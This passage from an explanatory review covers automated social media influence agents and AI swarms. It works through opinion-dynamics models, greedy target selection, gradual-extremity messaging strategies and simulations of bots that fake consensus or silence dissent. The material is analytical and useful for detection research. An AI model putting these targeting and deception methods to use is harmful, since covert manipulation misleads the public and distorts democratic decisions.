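# Automated accounts that steer public opinion on social media: how targeted influence agents work and what detection would need

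## What influence agents are and what it means to shift public opinion

An influence agent is an automated social media account that follows selected users, gets some of them to follow it back, and posts to them in order to change their opinions. Early ones ran on simple scripts. Today a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often writes the posts and may also choose whom to follow and when to reply. Such accounts usually belong to an influence operation, an organised and mostly covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) reports that the operators include governments, political parties, private contractors, ideologically committed citizens and people who do it for the money.

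Some of the researchers who laid the technical groundwork wanted to use the method defensively. Que, Rajagopalan and Zaman (2018) wrote *Penetrating a Social Network* with military units in mind that needed to show counter-propaganda to extremist sympathisers who had no reason to follow an official account. The US State Department had already tried to reach Islamic State supporters directly through a Twitter account in 2014, and critics widely judged it a failure.

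Mathematical models predict that a handful of accounts with fixed opinions can shift opinion across a network of tens of thousands of users. Studies of real people have mostly found small effects or been inconclusive. The gap exists partly because certain things must happen before an account can influence anyone, and partly because people use "influence" to mean several different things.

### How a post gets in front of a reader

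Following is one-way. If Ana follows Ben, his posts appear in her feed, the stream of posts she sees when she opens the app, but her posts don't appear in his unless he follows her too. In 2018, users of Twitter, now X, generally saw only posts from accounts they followed, so a new account with no followers had almost no audience. Its operator could have it follow a target, repost something the target wrote, or reply to the target. Twitter notified the target each time, and the target might then look at the account and decide to follow it, which is called a follow-back.

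Que and colleagues treated gaining follow-backs as an optimisation problem. Given a set of targets, the agent chooses whom to interact with, in what order and with which kind of interaction, to maximise the expected number of targets who follow it. It can also interact with people the targets already follow, since earning their trust may help it earn the targets' trust.

Most bots have done badly at getting people to respond. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and software, cites Twitter data in which 19 percent of all interactions were from bots to humans and only 3 percent were from humans to bots.

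Recommender systems have since become a larger second route into users' feeds. A recommender system is the platform software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, and it can show people posts from accounts they don't follow. X (2026) describes its "For You" feed as a mix of posts from followed accounts and posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from the rest of the platform, all ranked by one model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published the code in January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks.

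Facebook and Instagram have moved further from showing people mainly their friends' updates. In November 2025, the judge in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an American antitrust case, found that Americans spend 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on content from friends, according to Space Daily. Short recommended videos fill most of the rest. In a passage reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts*, the judge wrote that users who opened these apps a decade ago saw updates from their friends.

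How people have already reacted to a post strongly affects whether a recommender system promotes it. The code that Twitter released in 2023 predicted how likely a user was to like, reply to or repost each candidate post, using the author, the author's network, the text and any early reactions. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a post's first few minutes shape who sees it later. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first hundred posts that volunteers would see under each of X's two settings in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, which showed only followed accounts, newest first.

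A like therefore influences how the software ranks a post, and the count beneath the post signals to readers that other people approve of it. Operators can also buy some visibility, since X prioritizes posts from accounts that pay for its blue check mark.

An influence agent needs a follow-back or a recommendation before its arguments can have any effect, and a recommendation can lead to a follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that users they switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative political activists, and that users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there. One successful recommendation can therefore give an account a lasting place in someone's feed.

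### From scripted bots to AI swarms

A bot is any account that software runs wholly or mainly. The oldest kind follows a script, such as reposting everything with a certain hashtag or publishing a prepared slogan every two hours. On Twitter these bots mostly reposted, and they attracted fewer followers than people did. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite estimates that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter users were bots. Those figures describe an earlier version of the platform, and they were always imprecise because no clear line separates bots from hacked accounts, fake personas run by people, and "cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program run together.

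Language models have made the cyborg arrangement more capable. A person supplies the strategy, the local knowledge and perhaps an established reputation, while the model drafts, translates and produces many versions of the same message. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of risks in African countries, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) expect these hybrid operations to arrive before fully autonomous ones and call them the most immediate concern. An influencer or journalist who selects machine-written drafts and posts them under a real name is very hard to classify as a bot.

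An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions with little human direction. *AI-Gram* (2026) describes a working social platform where every account is an AI agent. At each step, a program gives the model its persona and some recent activity, and the model chooses one action from a short list: post, comment, reply with an image, like, follow or wait. The same design works on ordinary platforms. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers had agents operate accounts on live Twitter through an automated browser to study its recommendations. Across 243,259 encounters with posts, the agents opened the replies 57 percent of the time, ignored the post 37 percent, liked it about 6 percent, and followed someone 13 times. An influence agent would need different instructions but almost the same software.

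A swarm is many such agents working together. The most widely cited definition comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which appeared in *Science* in January 2026. A malicious AI swarm, on their account, is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
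3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses;
4. operates with minimal human oversight; and
5. can deploy across platforms.

They contrast this with older coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the platforms' term for accounts that hide who runs them and act together to mislead. Those accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and the resulting sameness made them detectable.

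The African study, by a different team with the same lead author, loosens the definition. It drops the cross-platform requirement, requires only "some degree of operational autonomy", and treats each property as a matter of degree. It also describes four levels of AI use. At the lowest, people use AI to produce content. At the second, people direct networks of distinct fake personas. At the third, agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, and at the highest, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. A flood of AI-written posts does not qualify as a swarm, and neither does a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a schedule. These distinctions matter for any claim that swarms are "already here". The team found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though all the components existed.

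### Reach, engagement, perceived opinion and actual opinion

Reach is how many people had a post on their screen, and how often. It is the easiest outcome to count and to overrate. Meta counts a Facebook video as viewed even if the user never watches it, according to the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Totals also don't show how unevenly views are spread among users. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016, were seen many times, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

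Engagement covers what people do in response, such as liking, replying, reposting, following and spending time on a post. It shows that somebody noticed, but it is weak evidence of agreement, because an angry rebuttal also counts as a reply and other bots can generate any amount of engagement.

Perceived majority opinion is what people believe other people think. Fake accounts can shift it without changing anyone's own views, by creating what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people agree. This impression can mislead professionals as well as ordinary users. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so a journalist there who judges national opinion from social media sees only a minority of people, along with any fake accounts planted among them.

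Actual opinion is what people themselves think, and parts of it can change separately. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread of answers). It also moved an index of their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change. A study that measured only party attitudes or platform use would have missed the shift in policy views.

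The way researchers summarise measured opinion can also mislead. Each person's opinion can be placed on a scale from 0, complete opposition to a proposal, to 1, complete support. The opinion distribution is the number of people at each point, and researchers can describe it by its mean, its spread, or the share of people above some threshold. Suppose ten people are about to vote, and anyone above 0.5 votes yes. An influence agent concentrates on the four who are nearly persuaded, but its posts unintentionally irritate the two firmest opponents.

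| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four supporters, each at | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four waverers, each at | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Two opponents, each at | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean opinion | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Yes votes | 4 | 8 |

The mean has not moved, but the proposal has gone from defeat to a landslide win. A survey that reported only average opinion would show no effect, although the rise in standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.29 would hint at one. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Moving the four original supporters from 0.80 to 0.90 instead would raise the mean to 0.58 without changing any votes.

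*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) models the two goals separately for this reason. An operator may want to raise the total of everyone's opinions, or to maximise the number of people past the threshold at which they vote, protest or buy something. The best people to target can differ between the two goals. The example favours the operator, though, because four people in ten are right beside the threshold and the agent knows who they are. Where few people are near the threshold, or nobody can tell which ones are, shifting opinions by 0.1 achieves very little.

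### The routes by which an account can move people

In direct persuasion, reading a post or arguing with the account changes a user's mind. In apparent consensus, several seemingly independent accounts voice or like the same view, and users drift toward what they take to be the majority. Silencing makes people who disagree less confident about speaking, without changing their private opinions, so a marginal view looks more common than it is. In relay, users who were persuaded or just entertained pass the message on, so an account can affect people who have never seen that account. Automated accounts can also distort what the recommender system promotes by liking and reposting in bulk, so that the platform shows the message to strangers.

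Only the first of these requires the account to argue well. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that bots with a weak direct effect on individuals can still have a large collective effect through persistence, placement and numbers, though part of their evidence comes from simulated populations. Relay can also continue offline. In much of Africa, radio hosts and word of mouth carry online talk to people who aren't online, and the clues that might have exposed a fake account are lost along the way.

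An influence agent can also deceive people about the issue or about its own identity. Musulan and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves them to choose, from manipulation, which shapes a decision through false beliefs or without the person's awareness. They add that an inauthentic campaign need not contain any false statements. An influence agent may argue fairly about a tax and lie only about being a neighbour who pays it. Apparent consensus depends entirely on this kind of lie, because ten accounts openly run by one operator represent only one opinion.

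### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show how opinions would change if people updated them by a stated rule. They can identify the users whose opinions most affect the whole network, but they can't show whether real people update their opinions this way. Many also leave out the hardest step, which is getting users to follow the agent. In Hunter and Zaman's model, for example, the chosen users already follow the agent when it is placed.

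Simulated platforms add feeds, recommendations and more varied users, so they can show whether a result from simple equations still holds in a more realistic setting. But designers or a language model still determine how the simulated users behave. Laboratory experiments show the messages to real people and assign them at random, which is the clearest way to establish that a message caused a change. However, participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike people scrolling on their phones.

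Field experiments on live platforms include that indifference, and the agent must also get users to follow it back. These experiments can measure every step from first contact to changed opinion if researchers can survey people as well as count their clicks. Records of real campaigns show what operators did and how far their posts spread, but they rarely include a comparison group and cover only campaigns that were caught. The number of uncaught campaigns depends on how well detectors work, and researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on accounts whose true nature they already know.

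## Mathematical models of a few fixed voices in a network

Most mathematical models of social influence build on an averaging rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they follow.

A connected group that follows DeGroot's rule ends in complete agreement. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, worked out what such a group agrees on and how long it takes. If influence runs both ways along every link and people weight their contacts equally, each starting opinion counts in proportion to the number of contacts its owner has. Suppose Carla knows Dev and Emil, who don't know each other. Carla has two contacts and the men have one each, so her starting opinion makes up half of the final one.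 If she starts at 1 and they start at 0, all three finish at 0.5. (They must also give a little weight to their own previous opinions, or the group would swap positions back and forth for ever.)

The time this takes depends heavily on the shape of the network. Where everyone hears everyone, a bigger group needs hardly any more rounds of averaging. In a ring, where each person hears only two neighbours, the number of rounds grows with the square of the group's size, so a ring ten times as large takes about a hundred times as long. This pattern holds only when opinions vary by degree. Ghaderi and Srikant point out that in the economist Glenn Ellison's earlier study of people choosing between two fixed options, the ring was fast and the fully connected group slow.

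An influence agent would have little effect in DeGroot's model, because it would contribute one starting opinion to the average and then its opinion would drift towards everyone else's. Real influence agents don't drift, because an operator decides what they post.

### Adding participants who never change their minds

A stubborn agent influences others but never changes position. Hunter and Zaman credit the idea to the physicist Mauro Mobilia, who asked in the title of a 2003 paper whether a single zealot affects an infinite group of voters. He used the voter model, in which people hold opinion 0 or 1 and occasionally copy a randomly chosen neighbour. Ercan Yildiz and colleagues later studied where to place stubborn agents in that model. With stubborn agents on both sides, other people keep switching between 0 and 1, but the probability that a given person holds 1 settles at the average of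 that probability among the people they copy. The same arithmetic applies in models where people average their neighbours' opinions.

Ghaderi and Srikant allow for degrees of stubbornness. In their version, people dislike disagreeing with their contacts and also dislike moving away from where they began. The best compromise is

new opinion = (sum of contacts' opinions + K × own starting opinion) ÷ (number of contacts + K)

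where K measures stubbornness. With K at 0, this is plain averaging. Someone with four contacts and a K of 4 gives their starting opinion half the total weight, and a fully stubborn person gives it all of the weight.

If a network contains fully stubborn agents and everyone else has a K of 0, each person's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions alone. The weights come from a random walk that starts at that person, moves at each step to a random person the current one listens to, and stops on reaching a stubborn agent. Each stubborn agent's weight is the chance that the walk stops at that agent.

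If there is only one stubborn agent and everyone can hear it, directly or through others, every walk ends at that agent. The whole population eventually adopts its opinion, however large the population, and posting less often only delays this. No real country behaves like this, but the example helps explain why these models predict large effects. Given unlimited time, nothing in their equations except another stubborn agent can prevent a stubborn agent from winning everyone over.

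### Hunter and Zaman's version for social media

Hunter and Zaman adapted the theory to a network like Twitter, where following is one-way and people post at different rates. At each moment one randomly chosen user posts, and some of that user's followers see the post. The post is a noisy expression of the poster's opinion, sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average. A follower who sees it updates as follows:

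new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × opinion in the post

The weight w can differ between people, and it can shrink over time to represent people becoming more set in their views. If w is 1 for the first post, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the person's opinion is the average of all the posts they have seen.

To find where this process comes to rest, consider one ordinary user. While the posts they see are on average above their opinion, their opinion tends to rise, and while the posts are below it, their opinion tends to fall. It stops moving only when the two balance, which gives the equilibrium condition

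sum over followed accounts of: rate × (that account's opinion − user's opinion) = 0

Each ordinary user therefore ends at the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often each account's posts reach them. The weight w does not appear in the condition because it multiplies the entire pull on the user. It affects how fast they move but not where the pull is zero. A gullible user and an obstinate one who follow the same accounts end up with the same opinion, which Hunter and Zaman call surprising.

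Starting opinions disappear for a related reason. Every post a user sees multiplies the weight left on their starting opinion by 1 − w. If the successive values of w are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original weight remains after 99 posts, and the weight keeps shrinking towards zero. If people harden faster, with values of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the weight never falls below one half, however many posts they see. Hunter and Zaman's theorem shows that starting opinions vanish if the values of w add up to infinity and can survive if the total is finite. If the squares of w also have a finite total, the noise in individual posts dies away as well.

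Hunter and Zaman cite political research finding that people are very open to changing their views in early adulthood and much less open later. This supports a shrinking w, but it can't show that w shrinks slowly enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes an infinite number of posts, and people read only a finite number.

The equilibrium condition has the same form as the law for an electrical circuit. Opinions correspond to voltages, and the rate at which posts travel along a link corresponds to how easily a wire conducts. Stubborn agents are like batteries that hold certain points at a fixed voltage, and the voltage at every other point adjusts until the current flowing in equals the current flowing out. Adding a bot to the network is like connecting another battery. The analogy is limited because a wire conducts in both directions, while a bot's followers have no effect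 on the bot.

### A network of two users

A small example shows how the equilibrium works. Ana and Ben follow each other. Ana also follows an account that always posts 0, and Ben follows one that always posts 1. All four post at the same rate. At equilibrium Ana is halfway between 0 and Ben, and Ben is halfway between Ana and 1:

Ana = (0 + Ben) ÷ 2 and Ben = (Ana + 1) ÷ 2

The solution is 1/3 for Ana and 2/3 for Ben. An operator now adds a bot that always posts 1, as often as the others do. If Ana follows it, her equation becomes (0 + Ben + 1) ÷ 3, and Ben's does not change. The table gives the result for each choice of follower.

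| Who follows the bot | Ana | Ben | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| Ana only | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0.70 |
| Ben only | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| Both | 5/8 | 7/8 | 0.75 |

The bot raises the mean opinion by 0.2 if Ana follows it, but by only 0.1 if Ben does. Ana and Ben influence each other equally, so the difference comes entirely from their opinions before either followed the bot. Ana's opinion was 2/3 away from the bot's and Ben's was 1/3 away, and a post's pull is proportional to that distance. When Ana follows the bot, Ben's opinion also moves to 4/5, the same value it would reach if he followed the bot himself.

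If Ana and Ben each vote yes when their opinion is above 0.5, the choice of whom to target matters even more. Winning Ana as a follower raises the number of yes votes from one to two. No votes change if Ben is won instead, because he was already voting yes and Ana's opinion stops at 0.4.

A bot with a moderate message can harm its own cause. If it posts 0.5 instead of 1, the mean opinion rises to 0.55 when Ana follows it but falls to 0.45 when Ben does, because Ben was already more favourable than the bot.

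### Choosing targets in a large network

Real networks are too big to solve by hand, so an operator needs a measure of whose opinion matters most, such as harmonic influence centrality. This is how much everyone else's average opinion changes, once the network settles, when a member's opinion is fixed at 1 instead of 0. Luca Vassio and colleagues proposed the measure in 2014, and Hunter and Zaman adapted it. Members score highly if they post often, many people follow them, and those followers hear few competing voices. The measure can also estimate the impact of bots already in a network.

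Centrality measures how much a person's opinion moves others, but not how far the bot can move that person, so it isn't quite a measure of who to target. Fixing Ana's opinion at 0 puts Ben's at 1/2, and fixing hers at 1 puts his at 1, so her centrality is 0.5. Ben's centrality is also 0.5, yet Ana was twice as valuable a follower.

Hunter and Zaman choose targets with a greedy algorithm. It finds the single target who raises the mean most, adds that person, recalculates, finds the best second target given the first, and so on. Calculating the new equilibrium for every possible set of targets would be impractical. For 100 targets among the 81,043 ordinary users in one of their networks, the number of possible sets has more than 330 digits.

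Diminishing returns limit how far the greedy algorithm can fall short here, although greedy choices can do badly in some other problems. In the example, winning Ben raises the mean by 0.10 when he is the bot's only follower, but by 0.05 when Ana already follows it. Hunter and Zaman proved that, in their model, adding a given follower to a larger set never gains more than adding the same follower to a smaller set within it, a property called submodularity. Adding a follower also never lowers the mean when the bot posts 1. A 1978 result shows that, under these two conditions, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best increase possible with the same number of targets.

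The guarantee covers the mean opinion but not the number of people above a threshold. Suppose that Ana and Ben each need an opinion above 0.61 to vote yes, and only Ben has one. Winning only one of them as a follower leaves Ana at 0.6 or lower, which gains no votes. Winning both puts her at 0.625 and gains one. The second follower therefore adds more votes than the first, which an algorithm that evaluates only one step ahead can't take into account.

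Hunter and Zaman had to simplify even the greedy method. On networks of hundreds of thousands of users, computing one equilibrium takes more than a second, so checking every candidate for hundreds of targets could take weeks. They therefore considered only the 1,000 users with the highest centrality at each step. Strictly, the 63 percent guarantee then applies to the best set within those 1,000.

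### The Twitter results

Hunter and Zaman applied the algorithm to two sets of Twitter users from 2018 and 2019. One set had posted about Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, and the other about the Gilets Jaunes, the French "yellow vest" protests. The Brexit data contained 27 million tweets and 18.5 million follower links, and the French data contained 3.2 million tweets and 2.3 million links.

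Hunter and Zaman could observe links and posting rates directly, but they had to estimate opinions. They picked out users who displayed strongly partisan hashtags in their profiles and labelled all their tweets as fully for or fully against. They then trained a neural network to tell the two groups of tweets apart. On tweets held back from training, it was correct 86 percent of the time for Brexit and 83 percent for the Gilets Jaunes. They used it to score everyone's tweets and took each user's average score as that user's opinion. Users who averaged below 0.1 or above 0.9 counted as stubborn, and everyone in between counted as persuadable.

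Into each network they placed one agent, with an opinion of 1 and an average posting rate, so that it wouldn't look like spam. With 100 well-chosen followers, this was the calculated effect:

| | Brexit | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable users | 81,043 | 38,483 |
| Share above 0.5 before | 7.4% | 73.7% |
| Users moved past 0.5 | 1,197 | 403 |
| As a share of persuadable users | 1.5% | 1.0% |

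For each follower it had, the account got about twelve people to change sides in the Brexit network and four in the French one, which is a large effect for one account. The overall change is modest, since support for Brexit among persuadable users would have risen from 7.4 percent to about 8.9 percent. A shift of 1 or 1.5 percentage points could decide a close vote, but neither population was nearly evenly split.

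Hunter and Zaman suspect that the agent did better on Brexit because far more users were still below the threshold and could be moved. That may be part of the reason, but the French network also had about 10,000 persuadable users below the threshold, and the number just below it probably matters more than the total.

The greedy algorithm beat simpler ways of choosing targets in most comparisons. Targeting the most frequent posters worked worst, targeting the users with the most followers worked better, and targeting by harmonic influence centrality was better still. In the French network, centrality eventually matched the greedy algorithm on the number of users with opinions above 0.5, a measure for which the greedy algorithm has no guarantee. Average opinion rose steeply over the first hundred or so targets and more slowly after that, which suggests that an operator gets much of the benefit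 from a short list of targets.

### When people ignore opinions far from their own

In all the models so far, a post pulls harder the further it is from the reader's opinion. An ardent pro-Brexit post moves a committed opponent of Brexit further than it moves a lukewarm opponent. Many researchers find this implausible and assume bounded confidence instead, meaning that people respond only to opinions close enough to their own. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026), a review of mathematical work on manipulation, gives the standard form, in which an opinion within some distance R of a person's own exerts its normal pull and an opinion further away exerts none. Populations under this rule often break into separate clusters instead of reaching agreement.

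The change can alter whom an operator should target. Suppose Ana and Ben ignore any opinion 0.5 or more away from their own. Ana, at 1/3, now ignores a bot at 1, so targeting her, the best choice in the original example, has no effect. Ben is close enough to the bot to listen, and targeting him still raises the mean opinion to 0.6.

The result changes again if the bot begins by posting 0.8. Ana listens, and her opinion starts to climb. Once she reaches 0.5, she is too far from the account that always posts 0 and stops listening to it. The bot can then switch to 1, and with nothing left to pull them down, Ana and Ben both end at 1. Under plain averaging, the same bot would have raised their mean only to 0.7. So although bounded confidence protects people from a bot that posts 1 from the start, it can leave them more exposed than plain averaging does to a bot that works up to 1 gradually.

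Kozitsin (2022), in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, looked for the best sequence of messages more systematically. His simulated people hold one of five positions from −2 to 2, and the operator wants as many as possible near −2 after 40 units of time. In his version of bounded confidence, meeting someone one position away changes a person's mind 10 percent of the time, and meeting someone at the opposite extreme does so 4 percent of the time. (He first tried a strict cut-off, but his numerical method couldn't handle it.)

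When everyone began at 2, the best plan he found had the bots argue for the neutral position for about half the period, then for −1, and for −2 only at the very end. Even so, the population finished at about 0.6 on average, still on its original side of neutral. When people began evenly spread over the five positions, bots that argued for −2 throughout did slightly better than bots that worked up to it gradually. So under bounded confidence, at least in this softened form, extreme messages can work if some people already hold opinions close enough to be influenced by them, but fail if nobody does.

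Kozitsin also used the records of about 1.6 million users of an online social network to estimate how likely people are to change their opinions. Users kept their own opinion about nine times in ten, whatever opinion they encountered, and some moved away from the one they encountered. With these estimates, the bots' best strategy depended on which way they were pushing opinion. Towards one end of the scale, they did best by starting moderate and becoming extreme. Towards the other end, with everyone starting at the opposite extreme, the reverse worked best.

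These strategies are the best found by a numerical search, and there may be better ones. Kozitsin also assumed that bots made up 40 percent of all accounts, several times the usual estimates for Twitter, and that any account could interact with any other. When he ran the gradual strategy in a simulated network of 2,000 with realistic gaps between people, opinions deviated from the predicted path.

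Extreme goals are also harder to reach in models that give the manipulator more power. Estrada and colleagues describe a model in which an outside party can push each person's opinion directly, as with perfectly personalised advertising. This party can bring everyone to any opinion it likes, but reaching a position near the end of the scale takes substantially longer. The researchers add that few real manipulators would have the resources to influence people one by one.

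### A threshold for a single bot

*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) assumes that people remember only a limited number of recent posts from each contact. Users post either 0 or 1, and a user's belief is the probability that they post 1. That probability depends partly on the posts they remember and partly on a constant that nobody else can change. Without bots, everyone's belief settles at the same level, whatever the shape of the network.

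A bot in this model posts 1 with a fixed probability, which Singh and colleagues call its strength. They proved that one bot raises everyone's belief if its strength is above the resting level and lowers everyone's if it is below. A bot at the resting level has no effect because it behaves like another user. In one of their simulations, the resting level was 0.1 and the bot supplied a fifth of the influence on each user. A bot of strength 0.8 raised beliefs to about 0.33, and one of strength 0.05 lowered them to about 0.08.

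The threshold therefore separates bots that push up from those that push down, and isn't a minimum strength for having an effect. A bot just above it has only a tiny effect. The theorem applies only when all users react in the same way. When users differ, so do their resting levels, and the same bot could be above one person's level and below another's, as the bot at 0.5 was for Ana and Ben.

The same paper gives a condition for two bots to cancel each other out. They must be on opposite sides of the resting level and reach the same people in the same proportions, and each bot's distance from the resting level multiplied by its influence must be the same. If the resting level is 0.1, an attacker's bot at 0.8 is 0.7 above it, while an opposing bot can be at most 0.1 below it. The defender would therefore need at least seven times the attacker's influence over every user. When a view is rare,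 promoting it takes far less influence than cancelling the promotion.

### How much of this applies to real people

Hunter and Zaman assume that the accounts their agents target will follow them back, although the most influential targets may be the least likely to do so. They also give a stranger's post as much weight as a friend's and assume that posting rates determine who sees what, which isn't true on platforms with modern recommender systems.

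A more basic difficulty is that the reported shifts are equilibrium values, which the models can take very long to reach. If a user's opinion is the average of the 10,000 posts they have read, and that average is 0.4, then 100 posts from a bot with opinion 1 raise it only to 0.406. To reach 0.7, the user would have to read 10,000 such posts and nothing else. For users whose opinions harden at this kind of rate, Hunter and Zaman proved that the remaining distance to equilibrium has an upper limit that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so cutting the limit to a tenth takes a hundred times as long. Actual convergence may be quicker, but even if the equations are right, a campaign of a few weeks could end with opinions almost where they started.

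The opinion estimates are also uncertain. An average of someone's tweets measures only what they say in public, and the classifier learned from people partisan enough to advertise their side. By this measure, only 7.4 percent of persuadable users in the Brexit network leaned towards leaving, although 52 percent of British voters had chosen to leave in 2016. People who tweet about Brexit aren't a representative sample of the electorate, and some don't live in Britain, but a gap that size makes it risky to read the results as predictions about voters. The cutoff between stubborn and persuadable users is also a guess. Hunter and Zaman got similar results when they moved it a little, but they did not test the case where many moderate people are as hard to persuade as extreme ones.

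That possibility would reduce the effects considerably. Suppose Ana and Ben each give their original opinion, 1/3 or 2/3, as much weight as one account they follow, which is K = 1 in Ghaderi and Srikant's formula. Without a bot, their opinions stay the same. If Ana then follows the bot, the mean rises to 0.62 instead of 0.70, so this mild attachment permanently removes about 40 percent of the bot's effect.

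News media can weaken an agent's influence in a similar way. *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto, 2024) adds to DeGroot's averaging a stream of outside signals, such as news reports, that people take in at every step. Starting opinions still have no lasting effect in this model, but the outside signals continue to shape opinions. If each person gives the media as much weight as all their contacts combined, influence halves each time it passes from one person to the next, leaving an eighth after three relays. Most of the agent's gains in the Twitter networks came from people who didn't follow it, so those gains depended on such relays.

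Researchers have been slow to test which of these rules people follow. Kozitsin writes that new models of social influence have multiplied much faster than tests of them. He cites an analysis of one leading journal, which found that papers that introduced a model without checking it against data tended to be cited more than papers that tried to check. Hunter and Zaman's study used real follower links, posting rates and tweets, but no account posted to the chosen users, so the study didn't test whether such posts would change their opinions.

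## Simulated platforms, from simple rules to language-model users

On a simulated platform, researchers can release fake accounts into a population, which would be unethical on a real one, record the result, and then run the same population again without them. Most of this work uses agent-based models, in which a program creates from a few dozen to many thousands of artificial users, gives each one a rule for reading, reposting and changing its opinion, and lets them interact for many rounds. The rule can be a line of arithmetic, or a language model can play each user. Simulations can also include factors that Hunter and Zaman's equations leave out, such as crowded feeds, recommender systems and people who keep their opinions to themselves, all of which change what a few bots can achieve.

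### Bots that silence people

*Are social bots a real threat?*, a 2019 paper by Björn Ross and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a simulation in which each user keeps one of two opinions throughout, so bots never change anybody's mind. It applies the "spiral of silence", a theory from the 1970s that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Hearing agreement raises a simulated user's confidence, hearing disagreement lowers it, and users whose confidence falls too far stop speaking.

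Ross and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 virtual participants who began evenly divided, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). They found that bots making up 2 to 4 percent of such a network could tip the apparent majority in two out of three cases.

A simplified version shows why so few bots can be enough when the two sides start evenly matched. Suppose 500 people support a proposal, 500 oppose it, and everyone hears everyone. Thirty bots join the supporters, so opponents hear 530 voices against their 500. If a tenth of the outnumbered side falls silent each round, fewer than half of the opponents are still speaking after seven rounds. But if the population had started with 400 supporters and 600 opponents, the supporters' side would still have been outnumbered 600 to 430 with the bots, and the supporters would have gone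 quiet instead.

In Ross and colleagues' simulations, the bots changed only what people thought others believed, so they would not have changed the result of a secret ballot unless people later adopted the opinion they kept hearing.

### Why a quieter bot can spread a belief further

In studies of real platforms, bots seem to reach few people directly, yet their messages often spread widely. Keijzer and Mäs (2021) argue in *The strength of weak bots* that bots may spread their content further because their direct influence is weak.

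Keijzer and Mäs used a model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod devised to study how culture spreads. In the main experiment, they placed 144 agents in a ring and linked each to its 12 nearest neighbours. Each agent held three beliefs, each with three possible versions. At each step, one agent sent a neighbour a belief on which they differed, and the neighbour adopted it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they had in common. Keijzer and Mäs then added one bot whose beliefs never changed. One of its beliefs was a version that no other agent held at the start, so they could trace which agents adopted it.

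Suppose Ana and Ben agree on two of their three beliefs, and Ana already shares the third with the bot. If she adopts one more of the bot's beliefs, she and Ben still agree on one, and he has a one-in-three chance of copying the next belief she sends him. If she adopts all of the bot's beliefs before he copies one, she and Ben have nothing in common and he stops listening to her. A bot that converts its contacts too quickly therefore cuts them off from friends they might have converted.

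When the bot sent 15 percent of all messages and had links to 5 percent of the agents, about 84 percent of the population adopted its belief, and 79 of those 84 percentage points came from agents it had never contacted. With links to 95 percent of the agents instead, about 77 percent adopted the belief, nearly all of them direct contacts. When the bot with the most links sent more messages, adoption among its own contacts fell from 84 to 55 percent. Contacts who had adopted the belief sometimes dropped it, and had no friends around them to reintroduce it.

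Keijzer and Mäs found the same pattern when agents broadcast to all their neighbours at once, when links ran one way as on Twitter, and when the network was less tightly clustered. In the main experiment, even the least active bot sent 5 percent of all messages, about seven times as many as an average agent, so their "weak" bots were weak only compared with the other bots. However, a further test with a bot no more active than other agents gave similar results. Even the most active bots won over about half the population, because nothing in the model contradicts a false belief and each run continues until no further change is possible. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis".

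This effect occurs only if people listen mainly to those who resemble them, so plain averaging can't produce it. The same assumption made a gradual approach more effective in the bounded-confidence models.

### Reaching strangers through the recommender system

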